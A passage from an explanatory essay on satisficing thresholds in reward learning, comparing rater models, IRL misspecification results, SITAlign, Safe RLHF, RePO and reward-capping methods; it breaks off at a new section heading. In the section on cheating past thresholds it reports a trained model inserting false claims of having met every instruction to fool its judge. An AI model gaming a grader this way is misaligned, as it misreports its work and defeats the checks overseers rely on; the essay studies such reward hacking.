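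A reward model can also make the opposite mistake and learn a slope where the person is indifferent. Suppose the four numbers are how many worked examples an answer contains, and the rater wants at least five. A very simple reward model might add a fixed amount to the score for each example, and the amount that best fits the same six pairs is about 0.31. This model predicts that nine examples will beat six 72% of the time, although the rater would choose each half the time. It also scores an answer with thirty examples 6.6 points above one with nine, more than twice the gap between acceptable and unacceptable answers implied by the rater's choices.

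Real reward models are neural networks, which can learn scores that level off after five examples. But if no answer in the data has more than nine, the comparisons don't determine how the model scores answers with ten or more. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out more generally that preference data leave a reward model's scores underdetermined outside the range the data cover. The scores might stay flat beyond nine examples or start climbing again, and if they climb, a language model trained to score highly will learn to add more and more examples.

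### When order looks like preference

The even split between the 6 and the 9 could have another cause. Like the diner who orders the first acceptable dish on the menu, the rater may choose the left-hand response if it is acceptable and read the other only if it isn't.

If developers randomize the order, equally acceptable responses each win half the time and the reward model learns the same two plateaus. Otherwise, it gives a higher score to whichever response appears on the left more often. For example, a response that appears on the left in 80% of its comparisons with an equally acceptable one will win 80% of them. Its score will be higher by ln 4, or about 1.39, which is nearly half the gap between acceptable and unacceptable. This could happen if an interface usually puts the newest model's response on the left.

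Even when the order is randomized, the learned gap depends on how many raters read both responses as well as on how much better one response is. Suppose half the raters read both and always prefer the 9, while the other half stop at the first acceptable response. The 9 then wins 75% of the time, for a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. If only a fifth of the raters read both, the 9 wins 60% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.41. Long responses might therefore show smaller gaps than short ones simply because fewer people finish them.

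To learn from a choice, an algorithm must know which options the person was choosing between, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it can get this wrong when it has to guess. They treat the options in a comparison as explicit, since both responses are on the screen. But a rater who stopped after reading the left-hand response considered only one of them. Developers could check for this by recording how far raters scroll and how long they spend on each response, much as the snack experiments used eye trackers.

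### How much harm does a wrong model of people do?

Researchers have studied this question most closely in inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm infers a reward function from what a person does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which wrong assumptions about how the person chooses are harmless. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann choice will still identify the best behaviour if the person's most frequent actions in every situation are exactly the best ones.

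The satisficer with a threshold of 5 picks the 6 and the 9 equally often. If the 9 is better for them, the condition fails, and the algorithm will treat the two as equally good. If they only care about reaching 5, the two options are tied for best and the condition holds. So the Boltzmann assumption is harmless for this purpose when people only care about reaching the threshold, but not when they use it to save effort.

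Recovering someone's complete ranking of behaviours is much harder. Skalse and Abate prove that an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann choice can recover it only if the person is a Boltzmann chooser, although the algorithm may assume the wrong β. An algorithm that assumes the person always acts optimally can't guarantee identifying even the best behaviour if that assumption is wrong in any way.

These results show when an inferred reward is exactly right, but not how wrong it might otherwise be. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, when actions vary continuously, a very small error in the model of the person can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. Their proof relies on a hypothetical person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

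The good news is a bound on the average error. If the reward depends on a set of parameters θ,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/*c*) × average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's.

The constant *c* measures how strongly the log-probability of each action curves as the parameters change. The bound holds only if *c* is above zero, which requires some curvature everywhere.

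Hong and colleagues tested this with Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They collected play from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position, and it did so more accurately as its model of the players improved. There was no sign that a small error in the model ruined the estimate.

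That is encouraging, but the bound doesn't cover a strict satisficer. Once an option passes the threshold, improving it doesn't change the probability of choosing it. With no curvature there, *c* is zero and the formula gives no limit on the error. A gradual threshold, such as the one in Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus's model, does curve, so the bound is more likely to apply to it. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sightedness, false beliefs about the environment and incomplete learning, but not satisficing, so their experiments don't show how large the error would be for a strict satisficer.

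However, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that none of the three standard models is robust to small changes in behaviour. These results concern what can be guaranteed without the curvature assumption, which is why they can be so much more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues' bound.

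Some evidence also suggests that modeling human choice accurately helps. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice did far more damage than irrationality that the algorithm modeled correctly. If the same is true of satisficing, a developer who knows that raters satisfice should use a model that accounts for it.

### Ties and thumbs

If a rater finds two responses equally acceptable, the obvious remedy is to let them call a tie, and people use this option when they have it. For *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people each compared 150 pairs of responses, one from a model before training and one from the same model after training. They called ties on 34%, 39% and 47% of pairs.

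Most preference datasets don't allow ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this does to the scores, using an extension of Bradley-Terry from 1967:

P(*a* beats *b*) = e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + θe^*r*(*b*)).

In this formula, θ is a number of at least 1 that controls how common ties are, and the probability left after wins and losses is the probability of a tie. If θ is 3, two equally good responses tie half the time. With the same θ, if *a* is better by 1, it wins 48% of the time, loses 11% and ties the rest. If raters have to choose and toss a coin whenever they would have called a tie, *a* wins 68% of the time, and fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of 0.77 instead of 1. Liu and colleagues prove that forced choices always shrink a real gap.

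Discarding ties has the opposite effect. In the same example, *a* wins 81% of the remaining comparisons, and the learned gap is 1.47. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Ties were most common between closely matched models (the median rate was 21% among the closest pairs), and leaving them out made the differences between such models look larger.

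Ties caused by a threshold follow a different pattern from ties caused by a small difference in quality. With a threshold of 5, the rater ties the 6 with the 9, which are three points apart, but not the 4 with the 6, which are only two apart. The tie model can handle this by learning plateaus again. A bigger problem is that a tie can mean that both responses are fine or that both are terrible. If every response to one request is acceptable and every response to another is unacceptable, all the comparisons are ties, and the reward model can't learn which request got the acceptable responses. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave its annotators separate labels for "tie" and "both bad / cannot judge", which partly fixes this.

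A more direct approach is to ask about one response at a time. *KTO* (2024) presents a training method that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. As *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) sets it out, the value of a response *y* during training is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *z*))) if it is desirable, and 1 / (1 + e^(−(*z* − *r*(*y*)))) if it isn't.

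The method estimates the reference point *z* from how far the language model has moved from its starting point, not from anything raters reveal about their standards, so *z* is not an aspiration level, although it resembles one. A desirable response also keeps gaining value however high its reward rises, although the gains become tiny well above *z*.

The labels themselves match Simon's division into acceptable and unacceptable, as long as people give them directly. But the standard academic datasets contain comparisons, so many of the experiments in *KTO* treat every chosen response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, which the paper calls a naive assumption. For our rater, this conversion would label the 6 undesirable whenever it lost to the 9, and the 4 desirable whenever it beat the 0. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from people avoid that mistake, but they don't record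 the difference between the 6 and the 9, even for raters who care about it.

### Raters who settle for any label

Raters can satisfice about the labelling itself, as well as about the responses. In 1991 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick used Simon's idea to explain why people who find a questionnaire tiring give an acceptable answer, such as the first reasonable option on the list. A rater with high standards for a chatbot's answers may still settle for a good-enough label by the hundredth one of the day.

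If careless labels are coin tosses, they shrink the gaps. When a fifth of all labels are random, an acceptable response beats an unacceptable one 86% of the time instead of 95%, and the gap between the plateaus falls from 2.94 to 1.82. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reports noise of more than 20% in many preference datasets and studies how to monitor and pay annotators so that they take more care.

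It is hard to tell from the labels alone whether a rater was careless or content with both responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time across 75 comparisons. Leaving ties aside, we would see this rate if everyone had an 80% chance of preferring one particular response each time they judged a pair, or if they had firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and chose at random for the rest. We would expect the second pattern from satisficers, who are firm when only one response is acceptable. The paper also found "slightly better" judgements so inconsistent that it tested its models only on pairs with a "much better" response, but that inconsistency fits both patterns too.

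Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses out of 100, they found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of these the content gave no basis for a preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A careless rater might do this, but so might an attentive one who thinks any polite greeting is fine and has no particular number in mind.

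Ghafouri and colleagues don't think inattention explains most of the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. They also found that in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. This may be partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, but the researchers leave open whether it would produce a better reward model.

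They list a test for satisficing in which the order of presentation is varied to see whether the preference changes. Their main experiments vary the occasion and the wording instead, so they don't measure how many raters stop at the first acceptable response.

### Imitating people by beating their standards

All these methods are meant to work out what people value. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to satisfy people without finding out where their thresholds are. The system learns from demonstrations, such as a beginner's landings in Lunar Lander. A landing can be slow and jerky and still be good enough for the beginner, so the system shouldn't assume that the beginner wants slow, jerky landings.

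The method starts from a list of costs, such as the distance from the pad and the speed of rotation, where less is always better. It assumes that each demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it. If the system does at least as well on every cost, its landing must be acceptable too, whatever weights and thresholds the person has in mind. During training, the system tries to reduce a quantity called subdominance, which in its basic form is

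Σ max(0, α*ₖ*(system's cost *k* − demonstrator's cost *k*) + 1), summed over the costs.

Each α*ₖ* sets the margin by which the system has to beat the demonstration on that cost. Suppose both α values are 1, and a beginner lands 3 metres from the pad with a rotation of 4. A system that lands 1 metre away with a rotation of 2 has a subdominance of 0. If it lands exactly on the pad but with a rotation of 5, its subdominance is 2, because landing more precisely doesn't offset the extra rotation. A demonstration stops influencing training once the system beats it by the margin on every cost, so poor demonstrations soon drop out and training continues with the good ones.

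Under some technical conditions, this also guarantees that if the system has trained on 100 demonstrations and 20 of them still influence it, its behaviour will be acceptable for at least 80% of new demonstrations, on average.

Shah and colleagues measured how often their method matched or beat a demonstration on every cost, relative to how often one demonstration matched or beat another. In Lunar Lander with computer-generated demonstrations, this ratio was 1.03 for the main version and 2.24 for the best version, while no existing method exceeded 0.02. The existing methods sometimes failed by optimizing too narrowly. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, one kept the pole almost perfectly upright but moved the cart far more than the demonstrators had. Existing methods did better elsewhere. On a simulated hopping robot, one reached 6.40, while the best version of the new method reached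 1.63.

Real people averaged 173 points in Lunar Lander. Using their demonstrations, the main version scored 193, while the existing methods all scored below zero. The other four versions scored between −487 and 6, so the result depends heavily on the details of the method. Nobody asked the players whether they found the system's landings acceptable.

*Value-Aligned Imitation via Focused Satisficing*, an earlier workshop paper (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2024), points out an advantage of low aspirations. If a system is much more capable than the people it learns from, it can satisfy people who want different things. For example, one player may care about landing precisely and another about landing gently. A skilled enough system can outperform both players on both measures without learning which player cared about which. This becomes harder as people's standards approach the limits of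 what the system can do. It also works only for the measures the system is given. If a player cares about saving fuel and fuel isn't one of those measures, the system can burn any amount and its landing will still count as acceptable.

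## What changes when a language model is aligned to thresholds?

Developers who can't find out people's thresholds can still choose some and apply them, either while a language model trains or while it writes. SITAlign, the steering method mentioned earlier, applies them while the model writes. Mohamad Chehade and colleagues presented it in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* at a 2025 machine-learning conference. SITAlign doesn't retrain the model, so a developer could in principle set different thresholds for each user or task.

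### How SITAlign picks each token

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. At each step, SITAlign replaces these probabilities with new ones that solve

maximize E[*Q*₁(*z*)] − *b* × KL(π, π₀), subject to E[*Q*ᵢ(*z*)] ≥ *t*ᵢ for every other measure *i*.

Here *z* is a candidate token, and *Q*ᵢ(*z*) is the score on measure *i* that the finished response would get on average if it continued with *z*. Measure 1 is the main reward, such as helpfulness, and the *t*ᵢ are the thresholds for the others. The KL term penalizes departures of the new probabilities π from the reference model's probabilities π₀, and *b* sets how heavy the penalty is. The solution is

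π(*z*) ∝ π₀(*z*) × e^((*Q*₁(*z*) + λ₂*Q*₂(*z*) + λ₃*Q*₃(*z*) + …)/*b*).

Each λᵢ is a multiplier, which acts as the price of falling short of a threshold. It is zero when the constraint would hold without it. To write a response, SITAlign repeats four steps:

1. Sample ten likely next tokens from the reference model.
2. For each token, estimate every *Q*ᵢ by having a baseline model finish the response and scoring the result.
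3. Calculate the multipliers.
4. Adjust the ten probabilities and draw the next token.

Suppose a reference model is equally likely to open its response in two ways. One leads to answers like A from the earlier example (9 for helpfulness, 2 for harmlessness), and the other to answers like C (5 and 9). If *b* is 1 and there is no threshold, A's opening becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as C's, because A scores 4 points higher for helpfulness. If harmlessness has to average at least 6, the multiplier is about 0.61, and the model uses A's opening with probability 3/7.

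SITAlign still adds up weighted scores, but the developer sets a threshold and the weight follows from it. The weight can also change from token to token. If someone asks how to cook pasta, every likely answer is harmless, so the weight on harmlessness should be zero and only helpfulness should count.

Finding the exact multipliers at every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation around zero, which can be badly wrong. In our example, applying the formula to the harmlessness constraint alone gives a multiplier of about 0.01 instead of 0.61, and the model would still use A's opening 98% of the time. The approximation is taken at a point where the main reward also has no weight, so it ignores how strongly helpfulness favours the harmful opening. Chehade and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from this approximation, but the bound allows errors in the multipliers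 as large as the multipliers' maximum possible size, and it doesn't show that responses will meet the thresholds.

### How well it worked

Chehade and colleagues first tested whether a threshold makes sense for harmlessness. They had the language model Zephyr-7B-β answer prompts from a safety dataset, and a reward model scored the answers between −36 and 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or more to be harmless, so raising scores further could improve harmlessness only a little.

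GPT-4 therefore considered up to one in ten of the answers above the threshold harmful. The 90% figure also comes from answers the model wrote without any steering. A method that steers towards high scores may find answers that score above −12 for the wrong reasons, and the figure may not hold for those.

They then tested SITAlign on three tasks:

| Main reward | Reward with a threshold | Model |
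|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Zephyr-7B-β |
| Helpfulness | Humour | MPT-7B-Chat |
| Summary quality | Faithfulness to the source | Minotaur-7B |

GPT-4 compared each response with one from the baseline model. The win-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the method's response won or tied. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of multi-objective decoding (MOD) on the first task and about 10% higher on the second. MOD maximizes a weighted combination of the rewards.

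However, MOD did better on the rewards that had thresholds. The two methods may therefore differ in how they trade off the same goals, and MOD might have matched SITAlign with more weight on helpfulness. The paper reports results for several SITAlign thresholds but no similar test of MOD's weights.

The threshold in these comparisons was also relative to a baseline. Chehade and colleagues required a 50% win-tie rate on the second reward, which means the model had to do at least as well as the baseline half the time. An answer can therefore count toward the threshold and still be dangerous if the baseline's answer is dangerous too.

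When the threshold was raised in the SITAlign experiments, the win-tie rate for the constrained reward rose slightly and then levelled off, while the rate for the main reward fell. The SITAlign paper takes this as evidence that meeting a threshold is enough. It could also mean that SITAlign ran out of better continuations among its ten candidate tokens. Human judges could help settle this, since GPT-4 both helped choose the threshold and graded the results.

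### Averages can hide harmful answers

In the example with two openings, the correct multiplier gives an average harmlessness of exactly 6 and an average helpfulness of about 6.7, but three users in seven get an answer that scores 2 for harmlessness. If every answer had to score at least 6 for harmlessness, the model could never use A. Its best option would be B, which scores 6 for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness. Constraining only the average raises helpfulness by about 0.7 points because it allows some harmful answers.

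SITAlign reapplies its constraint at every token, so it can sometimes correct a response that started badly, but not once every likely continuation is harmful.

Safe RLHF, a training method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages more widely. It uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives its objective as

maximize E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ *d*,

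where the averages run over all prompts and responses, and *d* is the limit. During training, a multiplier on the cost rises while the average is above *d* and can fall once it is below. A very cautious answer to one user can therefore make up for a dangerous answer to another.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes although half its responses are unsafe. Their method, RePO, counts only the violations. It trains the model to maximize

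reward − λ × max(0, cost),

with the usual penalty for departing from the original model. The response with a cost of −10 now counts as zero, so it can't offset the other one.

Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on two small models, with a cost limit of zero:

| Model | Method | Average cost | Responses within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% |
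| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% |

With Safe RLHF, the average cost was far below the limit on both models, but nearly a quarter of the smaller model's responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF and RePO had similar average costs on Alpaca-7B, but RePO produced fewer than half as many unsafe responses. RePO's responses were also more helpful on both models.

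These percentages come from a cost model like the one used in training. GPT-4, which rated responses to a partly different set of prompts, rated only 72% and 69% of RePO's responses as safe, compared with 51% and 46% for Safe RLHF. RePO therefore scored higher on both measures, but neither method made every response safe. In principle, RePO's constraint applies to each response, but in practice it is a penalty whose weight is capped.

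There is also a middle way, which is to limit how often answers miss the threshold. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, do this for models that write out their reasoning before answering. They require that

P(safety score of the next step ≥ *t*) ≥ ρ.

If ρ were 95% in our example, with a threshold of 6, the model could use A at most one time in twenty, however harmless its other answers were. Another system checks each step of the reasoning and inserts the words "Wait, think safely" only when a step scores below a threshold. It leaves the other steps unchanged, which is closer to satisficing than SITAlign's search for the most helpful continuation.

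Average constraints remain common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes Safe RLHF's objective as the standard one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test after training that checks an upper confidence bound on the cost. The test guards against a model that looks safe only because of a lucky sample, which is a different problem from safety compensation.

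In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply Safe RLHF's constraint without retraining the model. Like SITAlign, their method uses a multiplier, but it finds a single value in advance from a small set of prompts. Finding this value is easier because the average cost never rises as the multiplier increases, so the search can repeatedly halve the range that contains the right value. However, the multiplier no longer adapts to each request. Chittepu and colleagues also note that it has an exact meaning only for methods that choose between complete responses. They regard it as a heuristic for methods that steer token by token.

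Limiting the average is sensible for something like length, where a few long answers do little damage if most are short. It works poorly for instructions that could get someone killed, because a harmless answer to the next user doesn't undo the damage. But a strict rule for each answer depends on the classifier being right every time. If it wrongly flags a medical question, the model has to give a less helpful answer even though a full one would have been safe.

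### A threshold built into the reward

OpenAI used a per-answer reward to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward for a response to a safety-related prompt as

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's policy gets 1 for safety, and a severe violation gets 0. Being even more cautious than the policy requires earns nothing extra, so the safety score works like a threshold. Helpfulness has no such threshold, and the model tries to maximize it.

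The threshold is soft for borderline violations, so a borderline answer can earn more than a compliant one. A compliant answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6, while a borderline answer with a safety score of 0.7 and a helpfulness of 0.9 earns 0.63. To prevent this, developers would have to lower the safety score for borderline answers or reject them outright.

Yuan and colleagues compared this method with training a model to either comply or refuse. In a controlled experiment, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. The reviewers found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. These results support judging the answer rather than the request, but they don't isolate the effect of the threshold, because the new model also learned to offer safe alternatives when it couldn't answer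 fully.

### Putting a ceiling on the reward

The thresholds in SITAlign and Safe RLHF don't limit the main reward. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a way to limit every reward. They trained a model to raise each reward to its "proxy point", the level at which more reward starts to make responses worse, and no further.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2, an early language model, write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched the wording of a real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. Several other automatic measures of text quality stood in for human judgement. As either reward rose, quality by these measures first improved and then declined.

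Their most successful version solves

minimize KL divergence from the original model, subject to E[reward *i*] = proxy point *i* for every *i*.

This method is closer to Simon's rule for several goals than SITAlign is, because it sets a target for every reward and maximizes none of them. It picks the model closest to the original among those that hit the targets. It did better than ordinary training on a weighted sum of the rewards, and its performance was more stable when training lasted three times as long.

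A second version treated the proxy points as minimums, which ensure enough reward but don't prevent too much. The reward for intent rose past its proxy point, and this version did slightly worse.

The method depends on setting the targets accurately. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered them by 10%, quality improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower point. When they raised them by 10%, the model went past the point where the rewards were useful. The best target for one reward also depended on the other, so finding each one separately wasn't enough. To find the targets, developers need some measure of what they care about, such as human ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues later found a way to search for the targets during a single training run, but it still needed those measurements.

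Later work has tried to solve some of these problems. The usual way of adjusting the multipliers guarantees only that the average over training converges, but developers release the final model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) develops a method whose final result converges, with a separate minimum for each constrained reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried the 2023 approach with a language model as the reward model. It estimated the proxy point several times and used the most conservative estimate, which reduces the risk of overshooting but may lower quality somewhat.

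A simpler option is to change the shape of the reward so that it flattens out. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) replaces a score *r* with

ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(*r* − *r*₀)))),

where *r*₀ is a reference score for that prompt. If a response rises from three points below the reference to the reference itself, the new reward increases by 2.36. The next three points add 0.64, and the three after that add only 0.05. If we transform both scores in our example this way, with references of 5 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, and add them up, B wins, although no weighted sum of the original scores selects it.

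If the reference is too low, the reward flattens before the model has learned enough. A reference that is too high leaves the reward curve almost straight over the range that matters, so the transformation has little effect.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested different ceilings and curves for the reward. Lower ceilings reduced reward hacking, much as a stronger penalty for departing from the original model did. The best curves rose quickly at first and then flattened gradually. A curve that started slowly and then rose abruptly did worse early in training, and reward hacking followed later. A strict step from 0 to 1 would make learning harder still, because a model whose responses all fall short gets no signal about which ones are closer to the threshold. So even if people's values have a sharp threshold, a smoother reward may be better for training a model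 to reach it.

Flattening a reward weakens the incentive to score higher but doesn't remove it, because the curve still rises slightly. Some training algorithms compare several responses to the same prompt and rescale their rewards. If all the responses are well above the reference, the rescaling can magnify the tiny differences that the flattening was meant to make unimportant.

### Can a model cheat its way past a threshold?

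Chehade and colleagues leave open whether aligning models to thresholds reduces reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounded rewards among current remedies. Bounded rewards work best if a reward model's mistakes are mostly at very high scores. But if a simple trick is enough to reach the threshold, the model can use it and stop there.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) trained a model to follow lists of instructions. The reward was 1 if another model judged that a response met every requirement, and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the trained model added sentences claiming that it had followed all the instructions, to mislead the judge. The paper reports that training a better judge and adding two requirements that told the judge to look for such tricks solved the problem.

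*CARE* (2026) uses a similar defence. It multiplies the ordinary reward by 0 if a response breaks any rule against known tricks, so quality elsewhere can't make up for the violation. But the rules cover only tricks that a person or another system has already described.

The best evidence that thresholds can help comes from medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with checklists of things a good answer should contain. In the standard method, each satisfied item adds to the reward, so an answer can leave out the most important advice and make up the points with easy items, such as a reminder to drink water. The paper's alternative, ProRubric, sorts the items into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer satisfies every item in it. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

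The researchers measured coverage, which is the score on checklists like those used in training, and appropriateness, which is the score on separate criteria written by doctors:

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Adding up items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Adding up items improved coverage but halved appropriateness. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the resulting model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both the doctors' criteria. ProRubric's reply was about half as long and met both. Length wasn't the main cause, though, because shortening answers by 42% left appropriateness about the same.

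Grouping the original items without rewording them recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the all-or-nothing rule helped. But asking the judge for one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40% without any such rule. The main improvement may therefore come from judging the items together, and a threshold is only one way to do that. ProRubric also adds up the scores of its groups, so a model can still make up for failing one group by passing another. Appropriateness after training with ProRubric remained well below that of the model without this training.

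### Who sets the thresholds?

Chehade and colleagues say that finding a suitable threshold isn't particularly hard, and suggest using GPT-4's judgements or human feedback. That may be true for a given reward model and set of prompts, but a threshold such as −12 has no meaning outside that reward model. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so the right threshold could just as well have been −2.

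The same score may not mean the same thing for two prompts. Raters usually compare answers to the same request, so their choices don't show whether an answer that scores −12 on a cooking question is as good as one that scores −12 on a question about explosives. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* makes this point about its own reference scores and concludes that a single reference for all prompts isn't meaningful.

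Developers can fix this by asking raters whether each response is safe, as well as which response is more harmful. In the version of Safe RLHF that Peng and colleagues describe, the cost model learns from these answers to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. A limit of zero on each response then matches the line the raters drew between safe and unsafe, although a different group might draw it elsewhere.

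OpenAI set the threshold for GPT-5. According to Yuan and colleagues, the test in its earlier policy on illicit behaviour was whether a user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the response would make harmful action materially easier. For instance, a general overview of how thieves steal cars is acceptable, but detailed guidance isn't.

OpenAI also checked its results with reviewers who hadn't seen the policy. They rated 90% of GPT-5's responses as safe, compared with 85% for o3, an earlier model. This suggests that following the policy produces answers that other people tend to find safe. It doesn't show that the reviewers would have chosen the same policy, because nobody asked them where the safety threshold should be or how much helpfulness they would give up to move it.

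Chehade and colleagues expect acceptable thresholds to vary between users, and it makes sense to let each user set the threshold for humour or length. Harmlessness is different because the person asking for dangerous instructions may not be the one who gets hurt. If users could lower the harmlessness threshold, they would be accepting a risk on behalf of other people.

Whoever chooses a threshold needs to know how much helpfulness would be lost by enforcing it. A developer could show people pairs of answers just above and just below a proposed threshold, together with the change in helpfulness, much as Wierzbicki's software shows the alternatives around an aspiration level. People could then object to the answers, which is easier than objecting to a number like −12.

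## Can an agent plan and learn without maximizing?

Most methods for aligning language models to thresholds still maximize something, such as helpfulness, but the planner in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* does not. Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Jobst Heitzig and Joss Oliver published the paper in 2024 and corrected it slightly in 2025.

The planner chooses a series of actions in a world whose rules it knows. Each step changes one or more measures, such as the amount of fruit bought and the money spent, and the changes add up to a total for each measure. The user supplies the aspiration set of acceptable expected totals. For example, a user who wants ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each can write

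oranges + apples = 10, and cost ≤ 10.

This planner treats costs of 6 and 9 euros as equally good because both are acceptable. The set of acceptable results must be convex, which means any mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable. The user therefore can't ask for either ten oranges or ten apples while ruling out five of each.

### Working out what is feasible

Before acting, the planner works backwards from the end of the run. For each state of the world, it calculates a feasibility set, which contains every expected total it could still achieve from there. In a final state, that is just zero. For an action *a* in an earlier state *s*, the formula is

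feasible(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ given *s*, *a*) × (change on the way to *s*′ + feasible(*s*′)), summed over the possible next states *s*′.

The feasibility set of the state itself contains everything that one action, or a random mixture of actions, can achieve.

With a single measure, each feasibility set is a range from the lowest possible expected total to the highest. To find the two ends, the planner has to work out how to minimize and how to maximize the measure, even though maximizing isn't its goal.

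Suppose action *a* can yield expected totals of 0 to 4, action *b* can yield 6 to 10, and the user wants 5. Neither action can achieve this alone. The planner moves the target as little as possible to make it feasible for each action, which gives 4 for *a* and 6 for *b*. It then chooses between them with equal probability:

½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 5.

If it picks *a*, it aims at 4 for the rest of the run, and if it picks *b*, it aims at 6.

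But *a* can yield at most 4, so a planner that picks *a* has to maximize from then on. If the user has a wider aspiration and accepts anything from 4 to 6, the planner can aim for 2 to 4 after *a* and 6 to 8 after *b*. An even mixture of the two still averages between 4 and 6, and the planner no longer has to go to an extreme.

The planner must also divide its aspiration among the states that an action might lead to. Suppose *b* leads with equal chances to a bad state, where the rest of the run can total 4 to 8, or a good one, where it can total 8 to 12. The planner is aiming for 6 to 8, whose midpoint of 7 is a quarter of the way up *b*'s feasible range of 6 to 10. It therefore aims a quarter of the way up in each state, at 5 in the bad one and 9 in the good one. The new aspirations keep the same width, so they are 4 to 6 and 8 to 10, which average 6 to 8. Aiming for 7 in both states wouldn't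 work, because 7 is below the minimum in the good state.

### A guarantee about averages

Each of these steps keeps the average within the aspiration set. If the user's aspiration is feasible at the start and the planner's model of the world is right, the planner's expected totals are certain to be acceptable.

A single run may still miss the aspiration, and sometimes every run does. If *a* always ends at 4 and *b* always ends at 6, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 5, but no run totals 5. The fruit buyer could come home with nothing half the time and with twenty pieces the other half. Similarly, a language model can stay within a limit on its average harmfulness while some of its responses exceed that limit.

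Users can get round this by measuring whether an event happens. If a measure is 1 when the run ends with ten pieces of fruit and 0 otherwise, its expected total is the probability of success. Users can require that probability to be at least 90% and the probability of overspending to be at most 1%. They could also cap the probability of success at 95%. The planner would then have no reason to take extreme measures for the last few percentage points, whereas an agent with step-shaped values would do all it could to make success certain.

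### Planning with several measures

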